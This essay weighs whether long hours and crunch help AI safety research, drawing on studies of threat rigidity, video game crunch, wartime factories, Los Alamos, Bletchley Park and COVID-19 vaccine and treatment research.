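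Suppose a researcher on a safety team skips half her code reviews under deadline, while a colleague with spare time skips almost none. Her attention may have narrowed, in which case she should calm down and step back. But she may simply have to choose between a review and the deadline every week, while her colleague rarely does. Her judgment could then be as good as his, and she would need a later deadline or more help, because staying calm wouldn't give her more time. Schmied's claim that overwork reduces slack still holds in this second case, since a person with no spare time will skip more reflection even if her mind works normally.

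### Threat and stress

AI risk is frightening as well as urgent, and organisational researchers have a separate theory about fear. Drawing on existing evidence, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton argued in 1981 that individuals, groups and organisations all process less information and tighten control when threatened. Amabile and Conti (1999) applied the theory to a company that was cutting jobs. They describe a threat as an outside event or circumstance that people expect to harm their vital interests, which fits how most safety researchers see advanced AI.

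If the theory is right, an alarming forecast might lead a director to make decisions with two trusted colleagues, without asking the people who run the experiments. The staff might also do more of what they already know how to do. A team good at building tests for dangerous abilities would build more tests, even if the forecast implied that companies would ignore the results. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, a research review, reports that habitual responses sometimes work but often fail against a large, new and unforeseen threat.

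*Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) recommends a remedy from aviation, crew resource management, which trains flight crews to share information and to speak up when the captain may be wrong. A safety organisation could do something similar by asking its most junior researcher to speak first when the team decides whether to drop a project.

Researchers still don't know which threats make people rigid. In their literature review *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) called for work on which kinds do, under what conditions, and how the effects develop over time. Possible bankruptcy next month is a very different threat from a possible catastrophe in 2029. The catastrophe could frighten people less, or wear them down for longer.

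Laboratory studies of stress are better controlled but further from research work. In a typical experiment, people give a speech to unfriendly judges or hold a hand in ice water, and then take tests. A 2016 meta-analysis by Grant Shields and colleagues found that acute stress impaired working memory and cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between rules or ways of thinking. Its effects on self-control were mixed. Reduced flexibility is the more relevant problem here, because it makes it harder for researchers to abandon a failing approach. But the stress in these experiments lasts minutes, and someone who expects AI to be dangerous may feel calm on an ordinary day.

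### Time pressure and creativity

Teresa Amabile also studied time pressure in real jobs. She, Constance Hadley and Steven Kramer collected daily diaries from people on creative projects at several companies and published the results in 2002. People were generally less likely to think creatively on days when they felt more time pressure, but they tended to rate themselves as more creative on those days. A researcher who says she does her best thinking under pressure may therefore be mistaken, much as people on short sleep misjudge how alert they are.

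People could still be creative under high pressure when they believed the work really was urgent and could concentrate on one task for much of the day without interruption. Amabile and her colleagues described these people as feeling they were on a mission. On the more common bad days, meetings and requests broke up people's time and plans kept changing.

A sense of emergency can produce either focused or fragmented days. A team that cancels its meetings for two weeks to finish one experiment before a vote may do some of its best work. A team that responds to every new model with an all-hands call and a revised plan feels the same urgency but gets little time to think. Critch's advice to clear the calendar before adding hours fits the diary findings well. But the researchers didn't assign people to these conditions, so difficult projects may have caused both the pressure and the lack of new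 ideas.

### When pressure helps

The blueberry game also offers evidence for tight limits. Early shots in each round scored more because more targets were left, so firing once and moving on earned the most points per shot. Among players who couldn't borrow, the rich fired about 5.7 shots a round and the poor about 2.5. The poor earned 2.31 points per shot and the rich 1.67, although both groups did equally well on the first three shots. A small budget kept the poor from using shots on the last few targets.

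A deadline can help a researcher set priorities and start sooner. With a month left, she runs the one experiment that could change a company's decision and skips the four that would only make the paper look more complete. She also starts right away instead of waiting until she feels ready. A researcher with three years and no deadline can spend six months choosing software without anything forcing her to notice the delay.

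Having plenty of time can distort judgment too. A researcher who enjoys her slow project has a motive to believe that AI is far away, and an employee whose shares are rising has a motive to believe that it is safe. A commenter on Schmied's post pointed out that doing less isn't neutral, because people are also responsible for the harm they fail to prevent. Schmied replied that he didn't endorse doing nothing and that distortion was one consideration among many.

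The same commenter thought that what matters is whether the group reasons well. In court, the prosecution and the defence each argue for an assigned conclusion, and the better argument can still win. A community could likewise let some people pursue their projects single-mindedly as long as others argued against them. Schmied was sceptical. A business that misjudges its customers can fail, but nobody gets such clear feedback about the long-term future. He also guessed that the most influential people tend to work the hardest, in which case the people with the least time to reflect set the direction for everyone else.

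He said he would think more highly of someone who admitted to working too hard to think clearly and told others to be careful about listening to them. Without waiting for such an admission, a team could ask someone who isn't sprinting to review the project every month and give that person the authority to stop it.

### The companies now racing

Schmied's most serious example of good intentions gone wrong is that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He gives no details, but the history is well known. Shane Legg had written about the dangers of superhuman AI before he helped found DeepMind in 2010. Altman and Musk had both warned about AI before they helped start OpenAI in 2015, partly as a counterweight to Google, which by then owned DeepMind. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and set up a company with safety at the centre of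 its mission.

Worry about AI isn't enough to make someone start an AI company. The founders could have campaigned for regulation or done research at a university, but they also wanted to build the technology, which they expected to be enormously useful. They may also have wanted money, status or control. Short timelines can't explain much of the decision in 2010, when few people expected advanced AI soon. The urgency came mainly from rivalry. If someone else was going to build it, the argument went, a more careful group had to get there first. That argument can feel pressing even if advanced AI is 20 years away.

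Motives other than safety are enough to sustain a race. Meta and DeepSeek are also competing to build advanced AI, and neither began as a safety project. But they might have invested later, or less, if OpenAI had not shown what large models could do. So safety concerns probably affected when the race began and who leads it more than whether it happened.

Even a change in timing could do harm. Amodei now hopes that a slowdown would give researchers an extra year or two. If the safety-minded founders brought advanced AI forward by that much, they took away as much time as he hopes to gain. But without them, the leading companies might employ fewer safety researchers and might never have delayed a training run, even by six weeks. There is no way to test which effect has been larger over the last 16 years.

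The case illustrates Schmied's first step well, since people who feared AI may have hastened it, but it is weak evidence for his third. The founders may have made a reasonable bet given what they knew, and there is no clear sign that fear or long hours impaired their judgment. The reason for suspicion is that the argument for getting there first justified what many ambitious people already wanted to do. The argument also discourages scrutiny, because a founder who takes six months to ask outsiders whether the company should exist gives her rivals a six-month lead. Years later, a manager can use the same reasoning to shorten a safety test.

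## Crunch in video games and startups

For decades, video game studios have pushed skilled people to work long hours before a launch. Game development is more like AI safety research than making shells or answering phones is. Most game developers have degrees, many took the job because they love games, and a studio often has to ship before Christmas or the end of a financial year. The overtime also tends to be officially voluntary. *Crunch Time* (Edholm, Lidström and colleagues, 2017) draws on interviews with five people at four European studios. One programmer said his managers didn't mind if he went home at four, as long as he finished his tasks. People stayed late because they were proud of the game, their team leaders stayed, or they felt guilty about letting colleagues down.

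### The "EA Spouse" letter

In November 2004, an anonymous blogger called ea_spouse described her fiancé's hours at Electronic Arts (EA), one of the largest game companies, in a post called *EA* (2004). His only warning had been an interview question about how he felt about long hours. According to Stanford's *ea_spouse*, he thought nothing of it because almost every studio crunched at the end of a project. He was soon working a "mild" crunch of eight hours a day, six days a week. By the time she wrote the post, he was working from 9 a.m. to 10 p.m. seven days a week, with an occasional Saturday evening off (Salon, 2004). She added that the project had stayed on schedule and that the crunch had made no measurable difference to the game.

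Take This' *Crunch Hurts* (2016) identifies her as Erin Hoffman, a game developer herself, and puts the alleged average working week at 85 hours, with no extra pay. EA also faced lawsuits over unpaid overtime, three of them class actions, according to Crecente's *EA_Spouse* (2004). GameSpot's *EA addressing working conditions* (2004) reported on a leaked memo in which EA's head of human resources described plans to reduce crunch and pay overtime to more employees. He disliked the bad press but admitted there was "a core truth" at its heart (bippy, 2004, *EA Reconsiders Overtime Position*). EA's programmers eventually got a settlement of $14.9 million.

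When a salary is the same for 48 hours a week as for 85, the extra 37 hours cost the employer nothing, so a manager has little reason to check what they produce. Overtime pay gives managers a reason to check. A safety researcher on a fixed salary has to check for herself what her extra hours produce.

### How common crunch is

The International Game Developers Association (IGDA) regularly asks developers about their hours. The figures for 2021 and 2023 are from IGDA (2024).

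| Survey | Job involves crunch | Long hours that respondents don't call crunch |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 62% | no figure |
| 2019 | 41% | 35% |
| 2021 | 33% | 22% |
| 2023 | 28% | 25% |

Crunch seems to have become much less common since 2015, but some of the recent drop may come from people calling it something else. Between 2021 and 2023, the share reporting crunch fell by five points and the share reporting other long hours rose by three. The samples are also unreliable. Weststar and Lentini (2024) warn that the 777 respondents to their *Developer Satisfaction Survey 2023* heard about it by word of mouth and may not represent the industry. During crunch or other periods of long hours, 30% of respondents worked more than 60 hours a week and another 29% worked 50 to 59. Among employees, 44% said their employer expected such periods as a normal part of the job, and 44% said it didn't.

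Overtime is hard to call voluntary when people fear for their jobs. *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), a survey by the organisers of the Game Developers Conference, found that 28% of respondents had been laid off in the past two years. A developer who goes home at six may wonder whether she will be laid off next, even if nobody has asked her to stay.

### Do games turn out worse after crunch?

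In 2014, the Game Outcomes Project, a group of developers and academics, surveyed people about their teams and how their games had turned out, to learn what made the best teams effective (Tozour, Wegbreit and colleagues, 2014, *The Game Outcomes Project, Part 1*). The survey had more than 120 questions and over 750 responses, according to Lifehacker. The group scored each game on return on investment, reviews, delays and the team's own satisfaction with it. Byron (2016), in *Crunch*, reports that teams that crunched were generally less successful than teams that crunched little or not at all.

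The score may make crunch look worse than it is. A team that has fallen behind is more likely to crunch, and the delay also lowers its score. An exhausted developer may also be less satisfied with a game, even if critics like it.

A larger problem, which even a perfect measure of success wouldn't solve, is that games in trouble crunch more. In a hypothetical set of 100 games, half are troubled, and crunch has no effect on whether a game succeeds. Troubled games succeed 20% of the time and healthy ones 60%. If 80% of the troubled games crunch but only 20% of the healthy ones do, the success rate is 28% among games that crunched and 52% among the rest, so crunch appears to cut success almost in half. Even if crunch raised a game's chance of success by ten percentage points, the games that crunched would still do worse, at 38% against 52%.

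Edholm and colleagues studied 78 postmortems, accounts that developers publish after a launch, usually listing what went right and what went wrong. By their count, 35 mentioned crunch, and 60% of those also described planning or scheduling problems, compared with 35% of the other 43. Feature creep (adding features without allowing more time) or an oversized plan appeared in 49% of the postmortems that mentioned crunch and 19% of the rest. These problems often begin before the overtime does, and they could harm a game even if nobody worked overtime.

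Bugs came up as a problem in 37% of the postmortems that mentioned crunch and 12% of the others. This difference is harder to interpret, because tired programmers make more mistakes, but programmers also work longer when a game has many bugs to fix.

Ullmann, Politowski and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Game High-rated*, came to a different result using postmortems of 200 games and scores mostly from critics. Crunch was slightly more common among the 48 games that scored above 85 than among the rest, though no factor was strongly correlated with the score. The high-rated games had larger teams, with a median of 20 people against 11, so they may also have had more money. Postmortems also tend to list only five things that went wrong. The developer of a bad game may have had five worse problems than overtime to report, which would make crunch look rarer among bad games than it was.

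Both results may be right, because critics don't mark a game down for being late or for exhausting its developers. A studio can make a better game by crunching and then lose the people it needs for the next one.

Veterans' experience is a poor guide to whether good games require crunch. Warren Spector, who directed the acclaimed game *Deus Ex*, said that crunch would always exist in studios that strive for quality. But he also said he had never worked on a game without it, so he has nothing to compare it with. If, as Kotaku claims, almost every game in history took overtime to make, then overtime was common to great games and flops alike.

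### Short crunches and long ones

The effects of crunch may depend on how long it lasts. In the postmortems, Edholm and colleagues found 15 cases that lasted most of a project, ten that came in the last weeks before a deadline, and six that came in bursts of no more than two weeks. The short bursts had only good effects on the games and their schedules, although the developers were still stressed and frustrated. Crunch that lasted most of a project did the most harm to quality.

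A team that worked on *Splinter Cell*, a stealth game, reported that short crunches made the game better, and critics rated it highly. The small studio 8monkey crunched at the end of *Darkest of Days*, a time-travel shooter, with all-nighters and weekends at the office. Its developers burned out, and the game's performance and quality suffered. The producer of *Splinter Cell* also said his team regularly reviewed its schedule and adjusted its plans. A team that does this will probably notice problems early enough to fix them with a short crunch, so good planning may explain both the short crunches and the good game.

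The length of a crunch also depends partly on whether it works. Suppose a studio's staff work late for ten days to make their game run smoothly. If they succeed, the crunch ends and counts as a short one. If they fail, they keep going, and the same decision counts as a long crunch that went badly. An article in Game Developer similarly objects that a project's circumstances largely determine the kind of crunch, leaving the team little choice.

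Edholm and colleagues advise studios to limit crunch to two weeks at a time, and to use it only if they can't change the schedule or drop features. This is close to Salamon's view of brief sprints, and it is sensible even though the evidence is weak, coming from only six cases. But it limits the damage only if the team sets the end date in advance and stops then, even if the work isn't finished.

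Some studios avoid crunch by scheduling extra time for problems. Two studio heads in *Combatting Crunch from the Margins* encouraged their teams to leave as much as 15% to 25% extra time in the schedule, and said they delivered good games on time and within budget. They were describing their own management, so their account may be flattering. A company racing its competitors may be unwilling to add two months to a ten-month plan.

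### Time pressure in other software

Other software teams also face tight deadlines, and some researchers have studied the effects in experiments. In *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019) reviewed 102 papers and found that most of the high-quality studies reported higher productivity and lower quality under time pressure. The pressure usually came from misjudging how much work a project would take.

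Time pressure is different from overtime, since a programmer with a tight deadline can still go home at five. These studies are therefore better evidence for setting deadlines than for working 60-hour weeks. The gain may also depend on who does the work. Kuutila and colleagues cite a study in which time pressure improved the performance of professional accountants but worsened that of students. If the same is true in AI safety, a newcomer may do worse under a deadline that helps her supervisor.

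Newer evidence on crunch is thin. Hemraj (2025), in *Investigating Development Crunch in Games and its Impact on Creative Expression*, built a small game under tight time limits and describes losing polish, features and artistic scope. But he designed the project to mimic the compromises developers make in crunch, so it illustrates those compromises but is weak evidence that crunch causes them.

Byron says that after as little as three weeks at 60 hours, people may produce less than they would have at 40. The munition records don't show a fall that sharp, and he has no measurements from game studios. He urges studios to collect their own. His method takes the hours a team needs for each unit of work and subtracts the percentage of time the team spends fixing bugs. In his example, ten hours per unit becomes nine. This formula makes a team look more efficient when it spends more time on bugs,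 because the subtraction lowers its hours per unit. A simpler measure is to count the tasks a team finishes each week, leaving out any it has to reopen within a month.

### The Macintosh and Netscape

People often cite the team that built Apple's first Macintosh as an example of startup crunch, though Apple already had thousands of employees. In the autumn of 1983, many of the team's programmers worked until 11 p.m. or later, and Apple's finance staff gave the team sweatshirts that read "90 HRS/WK AND LOVING IT". Andy Hertzfeld, who wrote much of the system software, later recalled that most of the programmers were in their twenties, had few family obligations and were willing to put the project ahead of the rest of their lives for a while. Shortly before the launch, they asked Steve Jobs for more time. He refused and they still finished, so the long hours probably got the computer out on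 time.

Some of them later saw it differently. Burrell Smith, who designed the computer's main circuit board, left Apple in 1985 and taped over the 9 on his sweatshirt, so it read "0 hours". Bob Belleville, who managed the engineers, said in a 2015 documentary about Jobs that he had lost his wife and children in the process. He also wept as he read out a tribute to Jobs. He was clearly still proud of the work, so pride is a poor measure of how much he lost.

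People remember the Macintosh team's sweatshirts because the computer became famous. Many other teams worked just as hard on computers that are now largely forgotten, and few people ask their members whether the effort was worth it.

Jamie Zawinski, one of the first programmers at the browser company Netscape, kept a diary in 1994 about working through the night and sleeping at the office. In 2011, the technology blogger and investor Michael Arrington quoted it to urge people at startups to work harder and complain less. Zawinski objected that investors like Arrington profit when young programmers believe that sleepless work will make them rich.

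His point is partly about who bears the risk. Suppose an investor owns shares in 50 startups, and extreme hours raise each startup's chance of success from 4% to 6%. The investor can expect three successes instead of two, but each employee still has a 94% chance of working herself to exhaustion for a company that fails. An AI safety funder with 50 grants is in a similar position to the investor. A researcher who cares only about the total good done might accept the same bet, but the funder shouldn't assume that any particular researcher would.

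### Bugs that players can see

In the last months before a launch, a studio mostly knows what it has to finish. It may still find that the game isn't fun, but only three of the 78 postmortems listed that as a problem. A developer who knows which levels are missing can do useful work at midnight. Safety researchers often lack such a clear plan, which was Salamon's main reason for doubting that an emergency justified overwork.

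Mistakes in a game also tend to come to light. If the game crashes, a tester reports it and a programmer spends an afternoon fixing it. According to Kuutila and colleagues, researchers most often identify the effects of time pressure during quality assurance, when people are looking for errors. A broken safety test, however, can go unnoticed. If a tired engineer breaks a test for dangerous abilities, the test may detect none, which is also the result she would expect from a safe model. Crunch could therefore do more harm in safety research than in games, even if people make the same number of mistakes.

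A game studio that runs out of time can cut a level, and players may never miss it, but a safety team that skips a test may leave a dangerous ability undiscovered. If the launch date can't move, the team can at least make mistakes easier to catch. Before trusting a test that someone finished late at night, it can run the test on a model known to have the dangerous ability. If the test doesn't detect the ability there, it has a bug that the engineer needs to fix.

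## Wartime and pandemic research as tests of the sprint

Delay can kill people in a war or a pandemic, so extreme hours should be easier to defend then than in a game studio. Calls for a "Manhattan Project" for AI safety draw on this idea. Several wartime and pandemic efforts succeeded remarkably fast, but the governments behind them usually also hired thousands of people, spent huge sums, tried multiple solutions at once and dropped rules that slowed the work. It is therefore hard to tell what the long hours contributed.

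### The seven-day week of 1940

On 22 May 1940, as German armies advanced through France, Britain's Minister of Supply told firms with urgent contracts to work full time seven days a week, according to The Spectator's *Hours of Work in War-Time*. The evacuation from Dunkirk began four days later, and the army left most of its equipment behind. Many factories went to 70 or 80 hours a week. Hours were already long, with a group of engineering factories averaging 60 a week the previous winter. Some workers quietly arranged days off among themselves, so they worked less than the schedules suggest.

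The government's own researchers had warned against this. The Industrial Health Research Board, whose history Waldron (1997) outlines in *Occupational Health during the Second World War*, had studied fatigue in factories since 1918. The Spectator's *The Human Machine in War-Time* (1940) reported that in April the board had described a group of men whose output rose 22% when their week fell from 58 hours to 51. The output curve for munition workers in the First World War implies that the same cut would lower output by about 7%, so something besides the hours had probably changed.

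At first the long week seemed to work. In July, Herbert Morrison, the Minister of Supply, told Parliament that production had risen markedly. He attributed the rise partly to overtime and cancelled holidays and partly to increased effort, and thought it impracticable to separate them (Hansard, 1940). Workers who feared invasion may have produced more in every hour, including their usual hours. Munition workers in the previous war produced almost nothing extra by working more than 60 hours a week, so greater effort may explain much of the rise.

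A parliamentary committee found that weeks of up to 72 hours brought a "remarkable increase in output", but that output dropped after a few weeks, according to Otago Daily Times' *British War Factories* (1941). In July 1940 the Minister of Labour, Ernest Bevin, sent firms a pamphlet warning that weeks of 70 to 80 hours would quickly reduce what each worker produced. *The Labour Situation in Great Britain* (Owen and Little, 1941) reports that the pamphlet put the best week in many kinds of manufacturing at about 55 or 56 hours. Late that month, about nine weeks after the order, government ordnance factories began to give up the seven-day week, according to Auckland Star's *Epic Effort* (1940).

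In September Bevin called the long hours a "spurt" that nobody could keep up, and said production was beginning to decline. Heavy air raids on London had started by then, so fatigue alone may not explain the decline. Bevin still opposed seven-day working in November, telling Parliament that in the long run it reduced output and increased absence (Hansard, 1940).

According to Owen and Little, deaths from factory accidents rose from 96 in May to 129 in August and 168 in October. Tired people do have more accidents, but the factories were also hiring inexperienced workers and blacking out their windows. Deaths were highest in October, when most war industries were already cutting their hours, so long weeks can't be the whole explanation.

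Shortening the working week took much longer than lengthening it. In January 1941 the Minister of Aircraft Production, Lord Beaverbrook, asked 129 firms to keep work going through Sundays. In July 1942, men were still working more than 60 hours a week in two thirds of the government's engineering factories. Sunday shifts paid double, so ending them would have reduced workers' pay, and many people had come to see Sunday work as patriotic. The ministries did not settle on limits of 55 hours for men and 50 for women until late 1943.

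In 1942 and 1943, the Board tried to measure the effect of shorter hours by recording output for four weeks before a cut and six weeks after it. Hourly output rose in 15 of 21 groups. This is limited evidence for shorter hours, because someone who goes from 60 hours to 55 has to produce 9% more per hour to match her old total, and factories changed their designs and layouts during the study. The Board considered it firmly established that men doing manual work should not exceed 60 to 65 hours except in brief emergencies. It had not settled whether even shorter hours raised output further, as Clement Attlee told Parliament in 1944 (Hansard (1944)).

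Winston Churchill said in the summer of 1941 that output per head was a third higher than in the weeks after Dunkirk, according to Nelson Evening Mail's *Britain's War Production* (1941). Better organisation and more training could account for the increase, but it shows that the seven-day week had not pushed the factories to their limit.

### Where the extra fighters came from

Factories delivered 256 new fighters in April 1940 and 467 in September, an increase of 82%. Going from 60 hours a week to 72 adds only 20% to working time, which would explain about a quarter of the increase even if nobody had slowed down.

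*From Dunkirk to Pearl Harbor*, a chapter in a history of British war production, describes what else changed. The Ministry of Aircraft Production concentrated on five types of aircraft that factories already knew how to build in quantity. Those types got priority for materials and labour, and managers could take parts from other aircraft to finish them. Factories also used up stocks they would normally have kept for later months.

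This disrupted production for a while afterwards. Salamon's phrase "borrowing from the future" describes the tradeoff well, and it made sense here because fighters built after that summer would have come too late. The factories had a proven product, and the enemy was about to attack. A safety team is in a similar position if it has a working test and a launch in three weeks, but not if it is still looking for a test that works.

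### Los Alamos

The Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs, opened in the spring of 1943 and tested a bomb about 27 months later, in July 1945. Its staff usually worked six days a week and often returned after dinner, and the pace increased in the final months. Robert Oppenheimer, the director, became alarmingly thin.

Manhattan Project staff at Los Alamos generally kept Sundays for hiking, riding or skiing. The explosives chemist George Kistiakowsky used plastic explosive to clear trees for a ski run. The young staff had so many babies that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, complained. This research sprint therefore left room for the days off and children that some AI safety researchers are giving up.

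Few senior scientists left Los Alamos. Edward Condon resigned within weeks because he objected to Groves's security rules, and Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to having a bomb. Neither departure is evidence of burnout. But secrecy and the war made it hard for anyone to leave, so low turnover doesn't prove that the pace was comfortable.

Los Alamos accounted for only about 4% of the Manhattan Project's roughly $2 billion. Most of the money went to plants that enriched uranium and made plutonium, and the project employed well over 100,000 people at its peak. In 1942 its leaders couldn't tell which method of producing the material would succeed, so they paid for several. The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb passed through three different enrichment processes, none of which had been ready to do the whole job alone.

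The laboratory also worked on more than one bomb design. One used a gun to fire one piece of plutonium into another. In 1944 measurements showed that plutonium from the project's reactors would start to react too early for this to work. Longer hours would not have solved the problem, and Oppenheimer abandoned the design that summer. He could move people to implosion, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides, because a small group had been studying it since 1943.

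If a project has four independent approaches and each has a 30% chance of success, there is a 76% chance that at least one works. Putting 40% more effort into a single approach raises its chance to 42% at best, assuming that success rises in proportion to effort. Four approaches need more people, though, and most of the advantage disappears if all four rest on the same mistaken idea.

Many of the scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but almost everyone stayed and worked even harder. The war with Japan was still going on, and they were close to finishing two years of work. Even so, people who are working urgently can easily keep doing so after their original reason has gone.

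One fatal accident happened after the urgency had passed. In August 1945, six days after Japan announced its surrender, the physicist Harry Daghlian returned to the laboratory one evening to continue an experiment with no other scientist present, against the safety rules. He dropped a metal brick onto the assembly around a plutonium core, received a huge dose of radiation and died 25 days later. He may not have been tired, but a colleague might have stopped him from starting, and fewer colleagues are around late in the evening.

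### Bletchley Park

At Bletchley Park, where Britain broke German ciphers, the work lasted almost six years. The Germans changed their Enigma settings daily, so a message that took a week to decipher might be useless. Bletchley ran around the clock in three eight-hour shifts, and staff usually worked six shifts a week. Their 48-hour week was long but well below the factories' hours in 1940. The schedule was still hard on people because the shifts rotated, and someone who changed from nights to evenings might work 16 hours in one day.

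In October 1941, when work at Bletchley Park had fallen behind, Alan Turing and three fellow codebreakers wrote directly to Churchill to ask for more staff. One section had stopped working nights because its people were overworked, and this was delaying the naval keys by at least 12 hours a day. Turing and his colleagues asked for about 20 untrained clerks to restart the night shift. Churchill ordered that the codebreakers should have everything they wanted, and by the end of the war around 9,000 people worked at Bletchley.

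They also had advantages unrelated to their working hours. Polish mathematicians had broken earlier forms of Enigma and shared their methods in 1939, and machines called bombes searched for the settings. Even so, when German submarines adopted a new version of Enigma in February 1942, Bletchley could read few of their messages for ten months. The codebreakers worked hard throughout 1942, but they lacked information that longer hours could not supply. They could read the messages again after British sailors took documents from a sinking submarine, an operation in which two of the sailors drowned.

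Angus Wilson, later a well-known novelist, had a breakdown while working at Bletchley, and some of the young women who did the repetitive work collapsed and needed long rests. In the United States, William Friedman, who led the army team that had broken Japan's main diplomatic cipher, spent nearly three months in hospital in early 1941. He also suffered from depression in later years, so overwork may not have been the only cause. His team kept reading the cipher without him, but only because he had trained people who understood the work.

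The mathematician Jack Good annoyed Turing by napping on the floor during his first night shift. By his account, he later went to bed after failing to read a message and dreamed that the Germans had applied two layers of encipherment in the opposite order. He tried this when he woke, and it worked. One story doesn't prove that sleep helps codebreaking, but it does suggest that judging researchers by their hours at the desk can be a mistake.

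### The American research office

In 1941 the United States set up the Office of Scientific Research and Development to pay for military research. It signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, whose work included radar, fuzes that set off shells near their targets, antimalarial drugs and the mass production of penicillin. It spent 10 to 100 times as much on research as the government had before. When funding rises that much, even a 50% increase in everyone's hours would be a small part of the change.

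*America, Jump-Started* (2023), by the economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat, studies the lasting effects by comparing places and technologies that received more of the office's money with those that received less. Places with more wartime research had faster growth in patenting for decades and also gained high-technology jobs. The office favoured strong laboratories, which might have pulled ahead anyway, but the gap opened mainly after the money arrived.

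This supports Forethought's point that a research community built in a hurry can turn to other problems later. But patent counts don't show how many researchers left science after the war because they had had enough.

### Vaccines in eleven months

Chinese scientists released the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020. Within two days, Moderna and its partners at the US National Institutes of Health had settled on the design of their vaccine. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, less than 11 months after the genome's release, whereas earlier vaccines had usually taken years.

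People at the companies developing COVID-19 vaccines gave up holidays and weekends. But they could design the vaccines so quickly because researchers had already spent years studying related coronaviruses, including how to hold the spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. Most of the time after the design stage went into trials and manufacturing.

Pfizer's main trial had more than 40,000 participants and planned its final analysis after 164 of them had caught COVID-19. Scientists could not reach that number sooner by working longer hours. Reaching it took less than four months because the trial was so large and the virus was spreading fast. With half as many participants, it would have taken roughly twice as long.

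Governments removed much of the usual waiting. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, committed more than $10 billion and backed six vaccines based on three technologies. Companies scaled up production before they knew whether their vaccines worked, and regulators reviewed data as it arrived instead of waiting for a complete application. The authorities that did this still required large trials, so the risk they accepted was wasting money and doses, not giving people a vaccine that didn't work.

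### The RECOVERY trial and the hurried papers

RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for patients in hospital with COVID-19, enrolled its first patient in March 2020, nine days after its organisers drafted the protocol. By June it had enrolled more than 11,000 patients and found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Among patients on ventilators, 29% of those given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 41% of those who got usual care. The trial also found that hydroxychloroquine, which many doctors were already prescribing, did not help.

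The RECOVERY trial was fast largely because its organisers designed it to add little work for exhausted hospital staff. Doctors filled in a short online form, and the researchers took much of the later information from records the health service already kept. Britain's chief medical officers urged hospitals to take part instead of handing out unproven drugs.

Much other pandemic research was hasty and had weaker methods. In *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research* (2021), Jung and colleagues compared 686 COVID-19 papers with earlier papers in the same journals. The typical COVID-19 paper was accepted after 13 days, compared with 110 days for the typical earlier paper. The COVID-19 papers also scored lower on methods within every type of study, so a larger share of small case reports doesn't fully explain the gap in quality.

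Jung and colleagues didn't measure how long anyone worked, so their findings are evidence about hurried publication rather than overtime. Editors may also have knowingly accepted weaker papers, because in March 2020 a report on 12 patients was of some use to a doctor with no treatment to offer. But such reports do harm when people treat their findings as settled.

In May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study linking hydroxychloroquine to more deaths. The World Health Organization paused its own test of the drug within days. Outsiders then asked to see the data, but the company that claimed to own it refused, and the journal retracted the paper less than two weeks after publishing it. The RECOVERY trial continued because its independent monitors checked the trial's own results and saw no reason to stop.

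### Mobilisations that failed

Like the Macintosh team, the people behind these efforts are famous because they succeeded. Some of the people who failed also worked extremely hard.

In March 1944 Germany set up a special staff to raise fighter production, much as Britain had done in 1940. It imposed a 72-hour week on aircraft factories, concentrated on fewer types and used large numbers of forced labourers, including concentration camp prisoners. Fighter output more than doubled by September, but Germany was running out of fuel and trained pilots, so many of the aircraft were of little use. Someone who looked only at production would call this a success, and a safety organisation could make the same mistake if it doubled its output of papers when the obstacle was that companies ignored them.

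Effort can also go into a route that proves too hard. During the war, more than a thousand American and British chemists tried to synthesise penicillin. They learned a lot about the molecule but found no practical method, and the first full synthesis came only in 1957. Soldiers still got penicillin because other teams had worked on growing the mould in large tanks.

In 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. More than four decades later, after billions of dollars of research, none has been approved. The virus mutates rapidly and hides in the body's own cells, and the immune system almost never clears it. Even if scientists had worked every weekend since 1984, they probably still wouldn't have a vaccine. Vaccines proved feasible for COVID-19, but Merck still abandoned both of its candidates in January 2021.

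### What AI safety shares with these cases

| Case | Duration | Clarity of goal | Hours | Parallel paths | Result | Cost to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British factories, 1940 | Weeks to a few months | Very clear, proven designs | 70 to 80 a week in many factories | Few, resources concentrated | Output rose, then fell | Fatigue and absence |
| Los Alamos | 27 months | Clear goal, uncertain methods | Six days, many evenings | Several designs and ways of making material | Working bombs | Strain, fatal accidents |
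| Bletchley Park | Almost six years | Clear, with daily feedback | About 48 a week in rotating shifts | Several methods and machines | Many ciphers read, with gaps | Some breakdowns |
| COVID-19 vaccines | 11 months | Clear, measured in infections | Weekends and holidays at some companies | Many candidates | Several effective vaccines | Lost rest, hard to measure |
| RECOVERY | About three months to first result | Clear, measured in deaths | Little extra work per patient | Several drugs in one trial | One drug that saved lives, others ruled out | Mostly from the pandemic itself |
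| German fighters, 1944 | About six months | Clear target, wrong bottleneck | 72 a week | Few, resources concentrated | Output rose, little military benefit | Severe, including forced labour |

The biggest difference between AI safety and the successful wartime and pandemic projects is in how researchers can tell whether they have succeeded. A bomb explodes, a correctly deciphered message reads as German, and a patient is alive or dead after 28 days. No comparable test can yet show that an AI system far more capable than people is safe.

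How long a sprint would last is also uncertain. The longest hours in the British factories worked well for a few weeks, which would be enough to help with a launch decision but would cover only the early part of a crunch time of 6 to 18 months. Los Alamos kept up a demanding pace for over two years, but most of its staff had a weekly day off and could see their progress towards the bomb.

AI safety can copy the successes in other ways. Funders can back several approaches that don't depend on the same assumption, as the Manhattan Project did. They can also pay for slow preparatory work, since existing research and hospital systems were part of why the vaccine designers and the RECOVERY organisers were fast. Suspending rules is riskier. Drug regulators saved time by reading data early, but the rules that an AI company in a hurry might drop include safety tests.

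Working in shifts, as Bletchley did, may be a practical way to use the 14 days that Anthropic waits after training a model. Four people each working 48 hours a week could cover all 336 hours, with 48 hours left over for handovers, but they would have to learn to run each other's tests before the 14 days begin.

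## Working hours at the frontier AI companies

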